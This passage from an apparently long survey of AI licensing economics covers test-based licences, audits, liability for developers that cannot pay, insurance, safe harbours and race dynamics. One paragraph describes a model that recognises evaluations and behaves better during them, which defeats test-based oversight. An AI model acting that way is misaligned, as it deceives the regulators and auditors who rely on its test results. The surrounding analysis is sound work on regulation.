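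Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, are less worried. In their model, a 5% pass mark is about right for a drug with median revenue, and a mark between 10% and 20% would still keep out ineffective products for a cancer drug earning around $5 billion. Part of the difference is that Hossain and colleagues include the fixed cost of developing a drug, a median of about $650 million for cancer drugs, while Bates and colleagues count only the cost of trials because they assume companies already have plenty of abandoned candidates.

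Either assumption can apply to AI. If a developer expects before training that its model will fall short, it stands to lose the cost of both training and testing. Once it has trained the model, only the cost of the test can deter it. The calculation by Bates and colleagues is therefore the better guide for a release licence.

Hossain and colleagues also let applicants choose the size of the trial. Applicants with ineffective products choose the smallest trial allowed because it leaves the most to luck. A testing rule therefore needs a minimum trial size as well as a pass mark. Hossain and colleagues identify a critical pass mark at which every product better than the existing standard enters and no worse one does. A stricter test would discourage some applicants with good products without keeping out any more bad ones.

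Regulators may not notice that loss, because products whose makers never apply are not counted as failures. Loosening a very strict pass mark can even make the test look worse, because makers then submit products that are only slightly better than the standard, and these often fail.

### Which rules a test can enforce

The examples so far have one standard and two kinds of product. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask which rules for AI any licence of this sort can enforce. Let P be the distribution of test evidence that a provider's system generates, and let 𝒫₀ be the set of all distributions that break the rule. Each licence π on the menu allows earnings of up to π(Z) after evidence Z, and entry costs C. The regulator wants two things:

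- Every rule-breaker stays out: for every P in 𝒫₀, E_P[π(Z)] ≤ C for all licences π on the menu.
- Every compliant provider enters: for every P outside 𝒫₀, E_P[π(Z)] > C for at least one licence π.

Singh and colleagues prove that a menu achieving both exists if and only if 𝒫₀ is closed and convex. 𝒫₀ is convex if a random mixture of rule-breaking systems also breaks the rule. It is closed, roughly, if a system exactly on the border counts as breaking it.

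If a rule doesn't meet this condition, a provider can sometimes comply by combining models that each break the rule. Suppose a chatbot may give harmful answers to at most 12% of test prompts in English and at most 12% in Spanish. A provider has one model that gives harmful answers to 2% of English prompts and 18% of Spanish ones, and another with the reverse rates, so both break the rule. If the provider sends each prompt to one of the two at random, with equal odds, the service gives harmful answers to 10% of prompts in each language and complies, although neither model is any safer.

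On any licence, the mixture's expected payout is the average of the two models' expected payouts. If neither model can recover the entry fee, the mixture can't either. The regulator must therefore either offer a licence on which one of the bad models would also profit or shut the mixture out. Shutting it out also excludes an honest provider whose single model fails on 10% in each language, because the evidence looks the same.

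This argument assumes that the payout depends on a single observation. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, found that two independent observations can support contracts that one cannot, so a licence that depends on the joint results of many prompts may do better.

Checklists usually fail the condition for the same reason. A provider breaks a checklist by missing any one item, so 𝒫₀ is the union of the items' rule-breaking sets, which is rarely convex. The regulator can treat every mixture of bad systems as bad, but that makes the rule much stricter. In the chatbot example, it would have to refuse any model whose two failure rates add up to 12% or more, including one that fails on only 7% of prompts in each language. Alternatively, the regulator can limit the average failure rate, which satisfies the theorem. But a 12% limit on the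 average would admit both of the provider's original models, including the one that fails on 18% of Spanish prompts.

In the first of three experiments, Singh and colleagues banned three distributions over three possible outcomes, and a provider picked among the three at random. A regulator that compared the evidence with each banned distribution separately gave the provider a profitable licence, while one that compared it with all their mixtures did not. Which regulator did better depends on the purpose of the ban. If the regulator cares only about what users experience on average, a mixture with an acceptable average may be harmless.

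The second experiment used photographs of birds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appeared against water, so an ordinary classifier learned to rely on the background. The regulator set an entry fee of 15 and a cap of 250. It used 300 images to establish its baseline. After that, the licence of a classifier trained to avoid the shortcut grew to the cap, while the ordinary classifier never earned back its fee. The difference came from the hard images, such as waterbirds on land. The regulator had a considerable advantage, because it built the banned set from the ordinary classifier itself and so knew what a bad system looked like.

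The third experiment simulated a limit of 0.6 on the gap in how often a system gives two groups a favourable prediction. The licence deterred unfair providers without needing a list of unfair distributions. It also discouraged some fair ones, because it measured the gap imperfectly. Providers began to enter only when their gap fell to about 0.45.

### Applicants who know only the odds

Bates and colleagues acknowledge that companies seldom know whether their own product works. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) assume instead that each applicant knows only the probability that its product works. They design menus of tests from which each applicant chooses the one the regulator would have picked for it.

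Suppose a lenient test passes 5% of bad models and 80% of good ones, and a strict test passes 1% of bad models and 56% of good ones. The licence is worth $100 million. One applicant thinks its model is 80% likely to be good, and another thinks its own is 40% likely to be good. The regulator charges $26 million for the lenient test and $10 million for the strict one.

| Applicant | Expected gain, lenient test ($m) | Expected gain, strict test ($m) | Choice |
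|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (80%) | 65 − 26 = 39 | 45 − 10 = 35 | Lenient |
| Doubtful (40%) | 35 − 26 = 9 | 23 − 10 = 13 | Strict |

The confident applicant pays more for the easier test because it expects to benefit from the higher chance of passing. Shi and colleagues show that such a menu can match the error rates of a regulator that knew every applicant's odds, at an extra financial cost as small as the regulator likes. In their general result, the regulator can set the reward as well as the fee, but in licensing the market sets the reward, and it differs between developers. If the doubtful applicant's licence were worth $300 million, it would expect $79 million from the lenient test and $59 million from the strict one, so it would choose the lenient test too.

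Regulators could also ask applicants to forecast their results. A developer's estimate of how often its safeguards will fail gives a regulator more information than a pass, but many reward rules encourage exaggeration. Ramdas shows that under a standard reward every applicant with a useful product gains by claiming a larger effect, and that an applicant can make a useless product profitable by understating how noisy the test is. Ramdas constructs rewards that are highest on average when the forecast is true, assuming that applicants forecast before a test that the regulator can verify, and calls manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle".

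Testing in stages helps applicants that learn as they go. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) models an applicant that gathers evidence over time and can stop whenever it likes. A bad applicant's chance of ever reaching an evidence level of a is at most 1/a, so if reaching that level earns a payment of r, the expected payment to a bad applicant is at most r/a. With a $10 million entry fee, the regulator could allow earnings of $20 million when the evidence reaches 4 and a further $100 million when it reaches 20. A bad applicant's expected earnings would then be at most 20/4 + 100/20 = $10 million, which is no more than the fee.

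An AI regulator could use these steps for staged release, first to a few vetted customers and then to the public. But under this schedule the applicant keeps the rights it has earned even if later evidence is unfavourable. A safety regulator would want to withdraw them, which it can do for a hosted service but not for published weights.

The developer and the regulator may both be unsure whether a product works. In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026), the regulator refunds part of the testing cost only if it approves the product. In simulations with data on antibiotics, staged trials with the best subsidy raised the benefit to society by more than 35% over a single fixed trial. Such a refund is harder for a small opportunist to collect than an unconditional grant would be. But the regulator pays it only after testing,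 so the start-up must still find the money first.

### Paying for a look inside

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied a lender who must pay to learn how a borrower's project turned out. The best contract of a simple kind works like a debt. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender pays for an inspection only if the borrower reports that it cannot repay in full.

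An AI regulator could likewise concentrate its audits on claims that would excuse a developer from a duty, such as a claim that a model is too weak to need safeguards. It would still need to audit other developers, because a developer that accepts all the duties may fail to perform them.

The regulator does not need to check every claim. If a false claim saves the developer g and the developer pays a penalty of F when caught, then an audit with probability p deters the lie when pF ≥ g. With a saving of $60 million and a penalty of $240 million, auditing a quarter of the claims is enough. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) extends this by letting the audit probability depend on each applicant's report and on the overall pattern of reports. If suspiciously many developers described their models as low-risk, the regulator could audit that group more often.

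A regulator that cannot impose fines can threaten exclusion instead. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) models participants who permanently lose access if an audit reveals a lie. It finds that auditing everyone at the same rate is inefficient, because this wastes audits on participants with a lot to lose and does little to deter those with little to lose. Suppose a developer would gain $10 million by lying. An audit probability of 5% is enough to deter it if its future licence is worth $200 million, but if the licence is worth $20 million, the probability must be 50%. The regulator would therefore audit start-ups with the less valuable licences ten times as often, including those committed to safety.

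Audits can restore the separation that a rising licence value destroyed. In the running example, compliance costs the committed developer $40 million and the opportunist $100 million, and both apply when the licence is worth $150 million. The regulator now adds audits with a further penalty of $240 million. Auditors find a breach at 25% of opportunists and at 5% of committed developers, which also make mistakes. In millions of dollars, the expected gains become:

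- Opportunist: 150 − 100 − 0.25 × 240 = −10
- Committed developer: 150 − 40 − 0.05 × 240 = 98

The opportunist stays out, and the committed developer still gains $98 million. Any penalty between $200 million and $2.2 billion would also separate these two. This works only if auditors can tell them apart. If auditors found breaches at 15% of developers of each type, each developer would expect to pay $36 million and both would still apply. The example also assumes that auditors report what they find, which field studies of auditors give reason to doubt.

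A committed start-up whose licence is worth $50 million would lose $2 million under the same terms and would leave. Setting the penalty at 1.6 times each developer's licence value would keep it at $240 million for the large developers and cut it to $80 million for the start-up, which would then gain $6 million. But an opportunist with a licence worth more than about $167 million would again find it worthwhile to apply. A penalty of four times the licence value would deter opportunists of every size, since their expected fine would equal the value of the licence. But it would leave the start-up with no gain, and few companies could pay it.

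### Why some developers would let auditors in unasked

A regulator might not need to force developers to give access if refusing looked bad enough. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed how this can work when a seller can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose ten developers have safety records worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 to customers, who value each silent developer at the average for the silent group. If all are silent, the average is 5.5, so developers with 6 or more disclose. The average among the rest falls to 3, so those with 4 and 5 disclose. This process, called unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by disclosing.

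Disclosure often stops short of this because letting auditors in takes staff time and may expose trade secrets. If each developer in the example loses 2 points by disclosing, the process stops with developers 1 to 5 still silent, and customers cannot tell the middling ones from the worst.

When customers don't know whether a developer has run a test, its silence is a weaker sign of bad results, and a developer that suspects its results would be bad has a reason not to run one. A duty to test can therefore make voluntary disclosure more informative. Developers may also choose which tests to publish, so that every statement is true but the overall picture is misleading.

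Customers create the pressure to disclose, but the people at risk from a dangerous model may not be customers. Customers who want a capable, cheap model have little reason to punish a developer for staying silent about whether it helps with weapons. A regulator can create the pressure instead by treating a developer that refuses access as if the auditors had found the worst possible result. That rule would be hardest on developers with an honest reason to refuse, such as a start-up that cannot spare the staff.

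### Where tests stop being informative

Evaluations of AI systems are noisy, and developers can often repeat them privately. With a 5% false pass rate, a bad model that gets 20 independent tries has a 64% chance of passing at least once. Ramdas and Wang stress that evidence gathered in stages is valid only if nobody discards unfavourable results, so the regulator needs a record of every attempt. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that can reduce the number of tests needed by letting an auditor adjust the search for failures along the way. It sometimes reached a sound conclusion with as few as 20 observations. A pass under this method shows robustness only if the auditor is good enough at finding weaknesses.

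The system may also change after the test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined six providers of language models and found no contract that guaranteed a specific model would stay stable. Four document general model names that they redirect to newer models over time. Four also offer fixed versions, but a provider can change how it runs a model without changing the model. OpenAI states in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. A licence that depends on a test should therefore name a fixed version and expire when the provider changes that version or how it runs it. Chugg and colleagues point to one possible tool, a contract by Velasevic and colleagues that uses continuous testing to protect customers from a provider that covertly downgrades its model.

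Statistical contracts rely on test results to predict how the system will behave in use. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it makes those results unreliable. If bad models pass 60% of the time instead of 5%, a $10 million test deters only developers whose licence is worth less than about $17 million. Stricter pass marks do not help if the model behaves faultlessly during the test. Sampling from real use or examining a model's internal workings would make the difference between its behaviour in tests and in use harder to hide, but both require access to the company.

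Rare harms limit how well any reward scheme can separate safe developers from bad ones. Suppose an unacceptable model causes a serious harm once in a million requests and a safe one never does. Running 10,000 randomly chosen tests has about a 1% chance of exposing the bad model, so the two models produce the same evidence about 99% of the time. A licence can therefore pay the safe developer, on average, at most 1% of the maximum reward more than the bad one. If that maximum is $1 billion and the bad developer only breaks even, the safe one gains at most $10 million, which would not cover the committed developer's $40 million of compliance costs. Auditors can improve the odds of detection by testing for the harm deliberately, for example with requests for help with a weapon, but only for harms that someone has thought of.

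Menus also depend on applicants judging their own odds correctly, because overconfident developers would choose too lenient a test. In the example with two tests, suppose the doubtful applicant wrongly believes that its model is 80% likely to be good. It then chooses the lenient test, and its chance of getting a licence for a bad model rises from 0.6% to 3%.

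## Theory: liability when the developer cannot pay

Tests and audits check for harms that somebody has thought of. Liability can also cover harms nobody anticipated, because courts deal with harm after it happens. It can also separate safer developers from riskier ones, since developers that expect to cause more harm expect to pay more in damages.

In the running example with a licence worth $150 million, compliance costs a committed developer $40 million and an opportunist $100 million, so both apply. Now suppose that developers must also pay for any serious accident, that an accident does $2 billion of damage, and that the chance of one is 10% for the opportunist and 1% for the committed developer. The opportunist expects to pay $200 million in damages and the committed developer $20 million. In millions of dollars, their expected gains become:

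- Opportunist: 150 − 100 − 200 = −150
- Committed developer: 150 − 40 − 20 = 90

The opportunist stays out, although nobody has inspected it. But if each developer has only $300 million, a court cannot collect more than that. Expected damages fall to $30 million for the opportunist and $3 million for the committed developer, so the opportunist would gain $20 million by applying, and it does. A developer that cannot pay the full damages it may cause is called judgment-proof.

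Liability can deter an opportunist that cannot pay the full $2 billion. Its assets only need to exceed $500 million, because a 10% chance of losing $500 million cancels the $50 million it would otherwise gain.

### Liability or rules set in advance

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers usually know their own models better than officials do, which favours liability. Running costs also favour liability, because courts act only when something goes wrong, while a regulator must deal with every developer.

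The other two considerations count against relying on liability for AI. The victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. If victims sued and won only one time in five, even an opportunist with ample assets would expect to pay only $40 million, and it would still apply for a licence. Shavell (1983), the working-paper version, concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints.

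Regulation and liability can work together. In Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), using both is generally better because the regulator lacks information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. In the running example, a regulator without liability to rely on would have to add duties costing the opportunist more than $50 million to keep it out. At the same ratio of costs, these duties would cost the committed developer more than $20 million. If liability already costs the opportunist $30 million, the extra duties need to cost it only a little over $20 million, and they would cost the committed developer about $8 million.

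### How a lack of assets changes behaviour

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. Such people take on activities that are not worth the danger and take too little care in them. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on running it safely.

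Judgment-proof parties also have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses they would never have borne. A judgment-proof opportunist is in the same position, so a regulator cannot expect voluntary insurance to solve the problem.

A developer committed to safety because it cares about victims would take care even if it had no assets. Liability cannot distinguish it from an opportunist with equally little to lose, because both would apply for a licence.

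Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that firms can sometimes shield assets from liability. An AI company might put a risky model in a subsidiary that owns little else. The law can respond by making a parent company or lender liable too. This puts more assets at stake, and it improves safety directly if the parent or lender can see how much care the developer takes.

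### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

A regulator could require proof of assets or insurance before granting a licence, as Texas has done for oil and gas drillers. In the running example, a minimum of just over $500 million in assets would exclude every opportunist that liability does not deter, but also every committed developer with less than that.

In Shavell's 2005 model, the best asset requirement is always below the full harm. Someone whose assets fall slightly short of the harm has almost the right incentives, so admitting them does hardly any damage, and some of the people admitted are doing things worth the risk. But Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, concluded that it can be best to ban judgment-proof people altogether when people control the size of the harm instead of its probability. AI developers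 make some choices of this kind, such as whether to publish a model's weights or keep the ability to shut it down.

Compulsory insurance can admit people whom a minimum-asset requirement excludes. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100. The expected harm is 10, so the activity is worthwhile for people who gain 15 from it but not for people who gain 5. Requiring assets of at least 50 deters those who gain 5, but it also excludes everyone with assets below 50. Compulsory insurance for the full harm costs 10, which also deters those who gain 5 but allows anyone who can afford the premium to take part. A small safety-committed developer would much prefer compulsory insurance to an asset requirement.

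The committed start-up in the running example still cannot afford the $20 million premium for full cover, because it values its licence at $50 million and pays $40 million to comply. If its model could do $2 billion of damage, Shavell's reasoning suggests that it should stay out unless its work has benefits that its revenue does not reflect. If its small user base limits the damage to $400 million, fair cover costs $4 million and it can enter. Shavell adds that a firm without the cash for the premium need not give up a worthwhile business if it can borrow against future profits.

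All this assumes that insurers can observe how careful each customer is. If they can't, insurance may make customers less careful. Someone with $200,000 who faces a possible $1 million claim has $200,000 to lose, but only $170,000 after paying a $30,000 premium. In the 1986 model, compulsory full cover from insurers that cannot observe care leads people to take no care. An asset requirement does not weaken care in this way, so it can be the better rule.

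### What an insurer has to see

Suppose every licensed developer must insure against the full $2 billion. If insurers could tell the two types apart, they would charge the opportunist $200 million and the committed developer $20 million. These premiums would restore the effect of full liability, however few assets either developer had.

If insurers cannot tell committed developers from opportunists and expect equal numbers of each, they charge everyone the average, $110 million. The opportunist drops out because it would lose $60 million. The committed developer pays $40 million to comply and $110 million for insurance, which together equal the full value of its licence.

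This outcome does not last. With only committed developers left, each policy costs insurers $20 million on average, and competition lowers the premium to that amount. An opportunist would gain $30 million at that price, so opportunists return, and claims and premiums rise again. The market can settle at a premium of $50 million, where opportunists just break even. Insurers also break even at that price if they cover one opportunist for every five committed developers. This mix is better than equal numbers of each, but every committed developer pays $30 million towards the opportunists' accidents.

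Imperfect inspection would help. Suppose developers must apply before insurers inspect them and cannot withdraw afterwards. Suppose also that inspectors flag 60% of opportunists and 10% of committed developers. If insurers set separate break-even premiums for flagged and unflagged developers, a flagged developer pays about $67 million and an unflagged one about $25 million. Opportunists then break even when there is only one of them for every 17 committed developers.

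Insurers could not rely on accident records to tell committed developers from opportunists. If the chances of an accident are annual, 90% of committed developers would go ten years without one, but so would 35% of opportunists. Insurers have to keep monitoring conduct, because an opportunist can cut its safety work the day after buying a policy. Shavell (1986) points out that some kinds of care are easier to observe than others. An insurer can easily check that a safety device is in place, but not how well a nuclear plant trains its operators. Likewise, an AI insurer could more easily confirm that a developer has a testing team than find out whether managers act on the team's results.

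### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Damages deter only a developer that expects to pay them. Suppose an accident would lead to $2 billion in damages, and an opportunist with ample assets thinks its chance of causing one is 2% when it is really 10%. The opportunist expects to pay $40 million and applies for a licence. An insurance premium would instead reflect the insurer's estimate of the risk, but insurers have little to base an estimate on, and some major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies.

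Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study this kind of disagreement in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, a developer can release an algorithm to everyone or first try it on a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how harmful the algorithm is, but it also exposes more people to the harm. After the trial, the developer can release the algorithm fully or withdraw it. Developers are at least as optimistic about the risks as the rest of society, and they bear little of the harm, so without regulation they release too much too soon.

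Suppose a developer earns $10 from each user, and each user brings a 10% chance of $120 of harm to other people. The expected harm is $12 per user, so release is not worthwhile.

| Rule | What the developer expects to pay per user | Does it release? |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability, agreed view of the risk | $12 | No |
| Full liability, developer puts the chance at 5% | $6 | Yes |
| Liability capped at revenue, agreed view | $1 | Yes |
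| Charge for expected harm paid in advance, capped at revenue | $10 | No |

Full liability therefore works only if developers share society's view of the risk and can pay. The advance charge works better when liability is limited, but it distorts the trial stage. Each trial user costs society a net $2 but costs the developer nothing, because the charge equals what the user pays, so the developer runs too large a trial.

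Developers' private beliefs cause a further problem. An optimistic developer underestimates its own share of the harm and overestimates the chance that a trial will lead to a profitable release. To correct for this, the regulator would have to charge optimists more, which would give every developer a reason to feign pessimism. If the regulator instead sets one rate per user for all developers, it can still make the right decision about full release, by charging nothing or taking all the revenue, but it cannot produce the right trial size for every developer.

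Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule does better than any such tax. The regulator first either allows full release or caps the number of trial users, then approves or withdraws the algorithm based on the results. Optimistic developers all want a larger trial than the regulator does, so they go up to the cap, and the regulator doesn't need to know their beliefs. In the model, this rule achieves the best outcome even when developers have limited liability. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a company limiting a launch to learn about the risks.

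Earlier versions of the paper gave liability a larger role. Guerreiro and colleagues' 2023 version found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough alone, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome, even with limited liability, if testing was cheap. Their 2024 revision warned that, even with testing and approval, developers could build algorithms that were too novel or not novel enough. The 2026 version takes the algorithm as given, so that objection does not arise there, but it still applies to real developers, which decide what to train long before anyone tests it.

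The result also depends on whether society's beliefs about the risk are accurate, because the theory uses them to evaluate outcomes. If society is too pessimistic, the rule blocks useful AI models. The theory also assumes that trial results are public, but an opportunist would try to hide bad ones. If a release cannot be undone, as with published weights, the regulator cannot use a public trial to decide whether to stop it, and can only allow or forbid the release.

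Guerreiro and colleagues say that their trials are "not used to screen developer types". They consider developers who honestly disagree about risk, and the trials, like other tests, sort algorithms rather than developers.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour reduces a developer's liability in return for meeting a stated standard, as in California's SB 813. A regulator can treat it as one option in a menu, and developers accept it if the protection is worth more to them than the cost of meeting the standard.

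However, protection from liability is worth most to the developer most likely to cause harm. Suppose a safe harbour removes all liability, and meeting its standard costs a committed developer $5 million and an opportunist $12.5 million, the same ratio as before. Suppose also that the opportunist can formally meet the standard without becoming any safer.

| Developer | Gain with ordinary liability ($m) | Gain with safe harbour ($m) | Choice |
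|---|---|---|---|
| Committed, ample assets | 90 | 105 | Safe harbour |
| Opportunist, ample assets | −150 | 37.5 | Safe harbour |
| Committed, $300m in assets | 107 | 105 | Ordinary liability |
| Opportunist, $300m in assets | 20 | 37.5 | Safe harbour |

When developers have ample assets, the safe harbour brings in an opportunist that liability had kept out. If they have only $300 million in assets, the opportunist is the only one that accepts the safe harbour, so a public list of protected developers would direct customers to opportunists.

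Making the standard more expensive does not help in this example. The committed developer with ample assets accepts a standard only if complying costs it less than $20 million. At the same cost ratio, that standard would cost an opportunist less than $50 million, so the opportunist would still gain. The standard has to include work that is much more burdensome for opportunists than the licence's other duties are.

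The case for a safe harbour is stronger if the standard makes opportunists safer. The safe harbour then works like the negligence rule in Shavell's 1986 model, under which an injurer who took proper care owes nothing. Suppose an accident would cause $2 billion of harm, and an opportunist with $300 million could cut the risk of one from 10% to 1% by spending $28 million on real safety work. Under ordinary liability, the work would save it $27 million in expected damages, so it would not do it. Under a safe harbour, the work would save it $30 million, so it would do it, and the expected harm to the public would fall from $200 million to $20 million. A developer with less than $280 million would still ignore the standard. The safe harbour's advantage is also uncertain, because MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that ordinary strict liability can produce more care than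 negligence when care costs money.

The law could also withdraw the protection if investigators find after an accident that the developer had not met the standard. An opportunist with ample assets would then not apply if it expected investigators to catch it after at least one accident in five. But an opportunist with $300 million in assets would apply even if it was certain to be caught, because losing the protection would cost it only $30 million on average.

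In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose a safe harbour for companies that run AI agents, backed by a bond that the company can lose. The company's liability is capped while the agent stays within certified limits, which signed permissions in the computing hardware help to enforce. The size of the bond signals how confident the company is. A bond cannot put more money at risk than a judgment-proof developer has, but it does stop the developer from moving that money out of reach. The scheme excludes catastrophic and irreversible harms, which are the main reason for licensing frontier AI.

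A safe harbour could also lower liability without removing it. Suppose developers that meet the $5 million standard remain liable for up to $600 million, fully covered by their assets or accurately priced insurance. Expected liability is then $60 million for the opportunist and $6 million for the committed developer. The opportunist would lose $22.5 million by applying, while the committed developer would gain $99 million, which is $9 million more than under full liability. Insurers would have to cover $600 million instead of $2 billion, and victims would bear any losses above that cap.

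## Theory: rivals, private auditors and the option to leave

Courts and regulators can reach a developer only while it does business in their jurisdiction. A developer that finds a licence too burdensome may move abroad, and one that stays and complies may lose ground to a rival abroad that does not.

### Leaving for a lighter regime

In the running example, a licence worth $70 million leaves the committed developer $30 million after compliance costs and keeps the opportunist out. Now suppose any developer could clear $35 million in another country with lighter rules. Both developers would move there, and the regulator would have no licensees.

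The regulator can make leaving less attractive by letting only licence holders sell in its market. If a developer abroad could then make a profit of only $20 million, the committed developer would stay and the opportunist would leave.

When opportunists move abroad to avoid a licence, the licence separates them from safety-committed developers but does not prevent harm that crosses borders. If an opportunist's model has a 10% chance of doing $2 billion of damage around the world, the expected harm is $200 million wherever the company is based. The opportunist would not have built the model if it had nowhere to move.

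For harm of this kind, keeping the opportunist under inspection may be better than separating it from committed developers. Suppose the licence conditions would cut its accident risk from 10% to 4%, reducing expected harm by $120 million. The opportunist stays only if it makes at least $20 million after paying $100 million to comply, so the licence would have to bring in at least $120 million. Committed developers would also apply for a licence that brought in that much, so the register would no longer show who was committed, but the public would be safer.

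Tying market access to the licence also does more to keep large developers from leaving than small ones. The committed start-up from the earlier examples earns $50 million with a licence, of which $10 million is profit. If its earnings abroad are the same share of its licensed earnings as a large developer's, it would make a profit of about $14 million there, so it would leave. The rule does nothing to keep a developer that gives its model away or uses it only for its own research.

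Some financial firms have switched to lighter regulators in this way. With AI, there is a further danger that domestic rules let a foreign rival catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, a leader and a follower that is six months behind, keeps racing and learns from the leader's advances. In the paper's illustrative calibration, two domestic rules, one of them a monthly ceiling on risk, lower the leading country's own risk of catastrophe but raise the risk for the world as a whole. This happens because they slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when the follower can catch up with very capable systems of its own.

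### Why developers race

A licence condition that takes time to meet hurts a developer more when a rival is working on the same thing. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2022) models two developers racing for a large prize. Safe development costs money in every round. Unsafe development costs nothing and, in the main example, is 1.5 times as fast, but a disaster may wipe out everything the unsafe developer has gained. With the paper's settings and a 60% chance of disaster, a developer's expected payoff per round is roughly as follows.

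| | Rival develops safely | Rival develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 1 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Each developer does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does, so both end up with 31 when they could have had 51.

Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but they keep the prize only if they avoid disaster. Safety is therefore better for the pair if 1 > 1.5 × (1 − risk), which means a risk of disaster above 33%. Above 78%, developers that copy whoever is doing best learn to be safe without a regulator. Rules are needed only between these two thresholds, where safety is better for the pair but developers do not learn it on their own.

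The model includes only developers' gains and losses, so under it a 30% chance of disaster is acceptable in exchange for faster development. If an AI disaster would also hurt the public, the lower limit should be far below 33%.

In one such game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the unsafe move pays more in every round but raises the player's own chance of losing everything at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that a rival's last choice strongly predicted a human player's next one, while changing the maximum risk had no statistically clear effect. If developers behave like these players, one opportunist in a market could change how the others act.

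### When a commitment pays

Han and colleagues then let the two developers pledge to work safely. The pledge binds only if both make it, and a developer that breaks it faces a penalty that slows it down. Some developers pledge honestly, work safely with a partner that has also pledged, and work unsafely with anyone else. Others pledge and cheat, and still others don't pledge and either take risks openly or work safely anyway.

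An honest developer benefits from pledging because it then faces a safe rival. If it refuses to pledge, it faces an unsafe one. Without a penalty, however, a developer that pledges falsely earns 61, while its honest partner earns 1.

Whether cheats survive depends on how much punishing them slows the developer that does it. In one setting, punishing cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher still wins the race. In another, punishing brings the punisher to a standstill and the cheat wins at half speed. Han and colleagues found that false pledgers can persist in that setting. If a public body imposes the penalty, no developer has to slow itself down to punish a cheat, and the results were similar when one did.

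In this model, a developer's refusal to pledge can reveal that it is a risk-taker, which a licensing authority would want to know. But when the chance of disaster is high, safe developers that do not pledge prevail, because they already benefit from being safe and a pledge adds nothing. Refusal would then be no evidence of opportunism. The model also assumes that a partner always discovers a broken pledge.

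In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to be first, and safety makes a catastrophe less likely. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so the race is faster and riskier.

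A licence that admits small entrants committed to safety could therefore raise the risk even if every entrant is sincere. But a regulator that admits only a few large companies depends heavily on having chosen the right ones. The model covers how the number of firms changes their incentives, but not how an official could tell careful firms from careless ones.

Above a certain market size, firms in the model race even though they expect reaching the goal to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so it still has reason to try to win. In that situation, a developer's decision to race is poor evidence that it doesn't care about safety.

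The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), in its account of the model, reports that a firm that convincingly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that this depends on the prize and the number of competitors. In Gan's model, arriving early improves a company's chance of a commercial prize worth Π, every company is worth B even without the prize, and a catastrophe at any company destroys them all. If one of N evenly matched companies slows down slightly, the others slow down only if

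Π/B > N(N − 2).

If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. With two companies, the condition always holds. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3B, and with four, more than 8B. A commitment is therefore more likely to be exploited when more companies compete.

A large sacrifice by one company reduces the risk of catastrophe, but greatly hurts that company's prospects. In Gan's example, three companies each spend half their computing power on making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one cuts this research almost to nothing, the others cut theirs to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. By Gan's formula, the first company's chance of the prize would drop from one in three to about 1%. A rule imposing the same cut on all three would lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

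Licences that require safety work but don't limit speed reduce risk less than they appear to. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% made the companies race harder, and the chance of catastrophe fell only to 54%. Adding a common speed limit brought it down to 4%. These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts, since the starting chance of 75% comes from a worked example by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. With a starting chance of 25%, the incentive to race is weaker but still present. The companies in the model are also identical, so none is more committed to safety than another.

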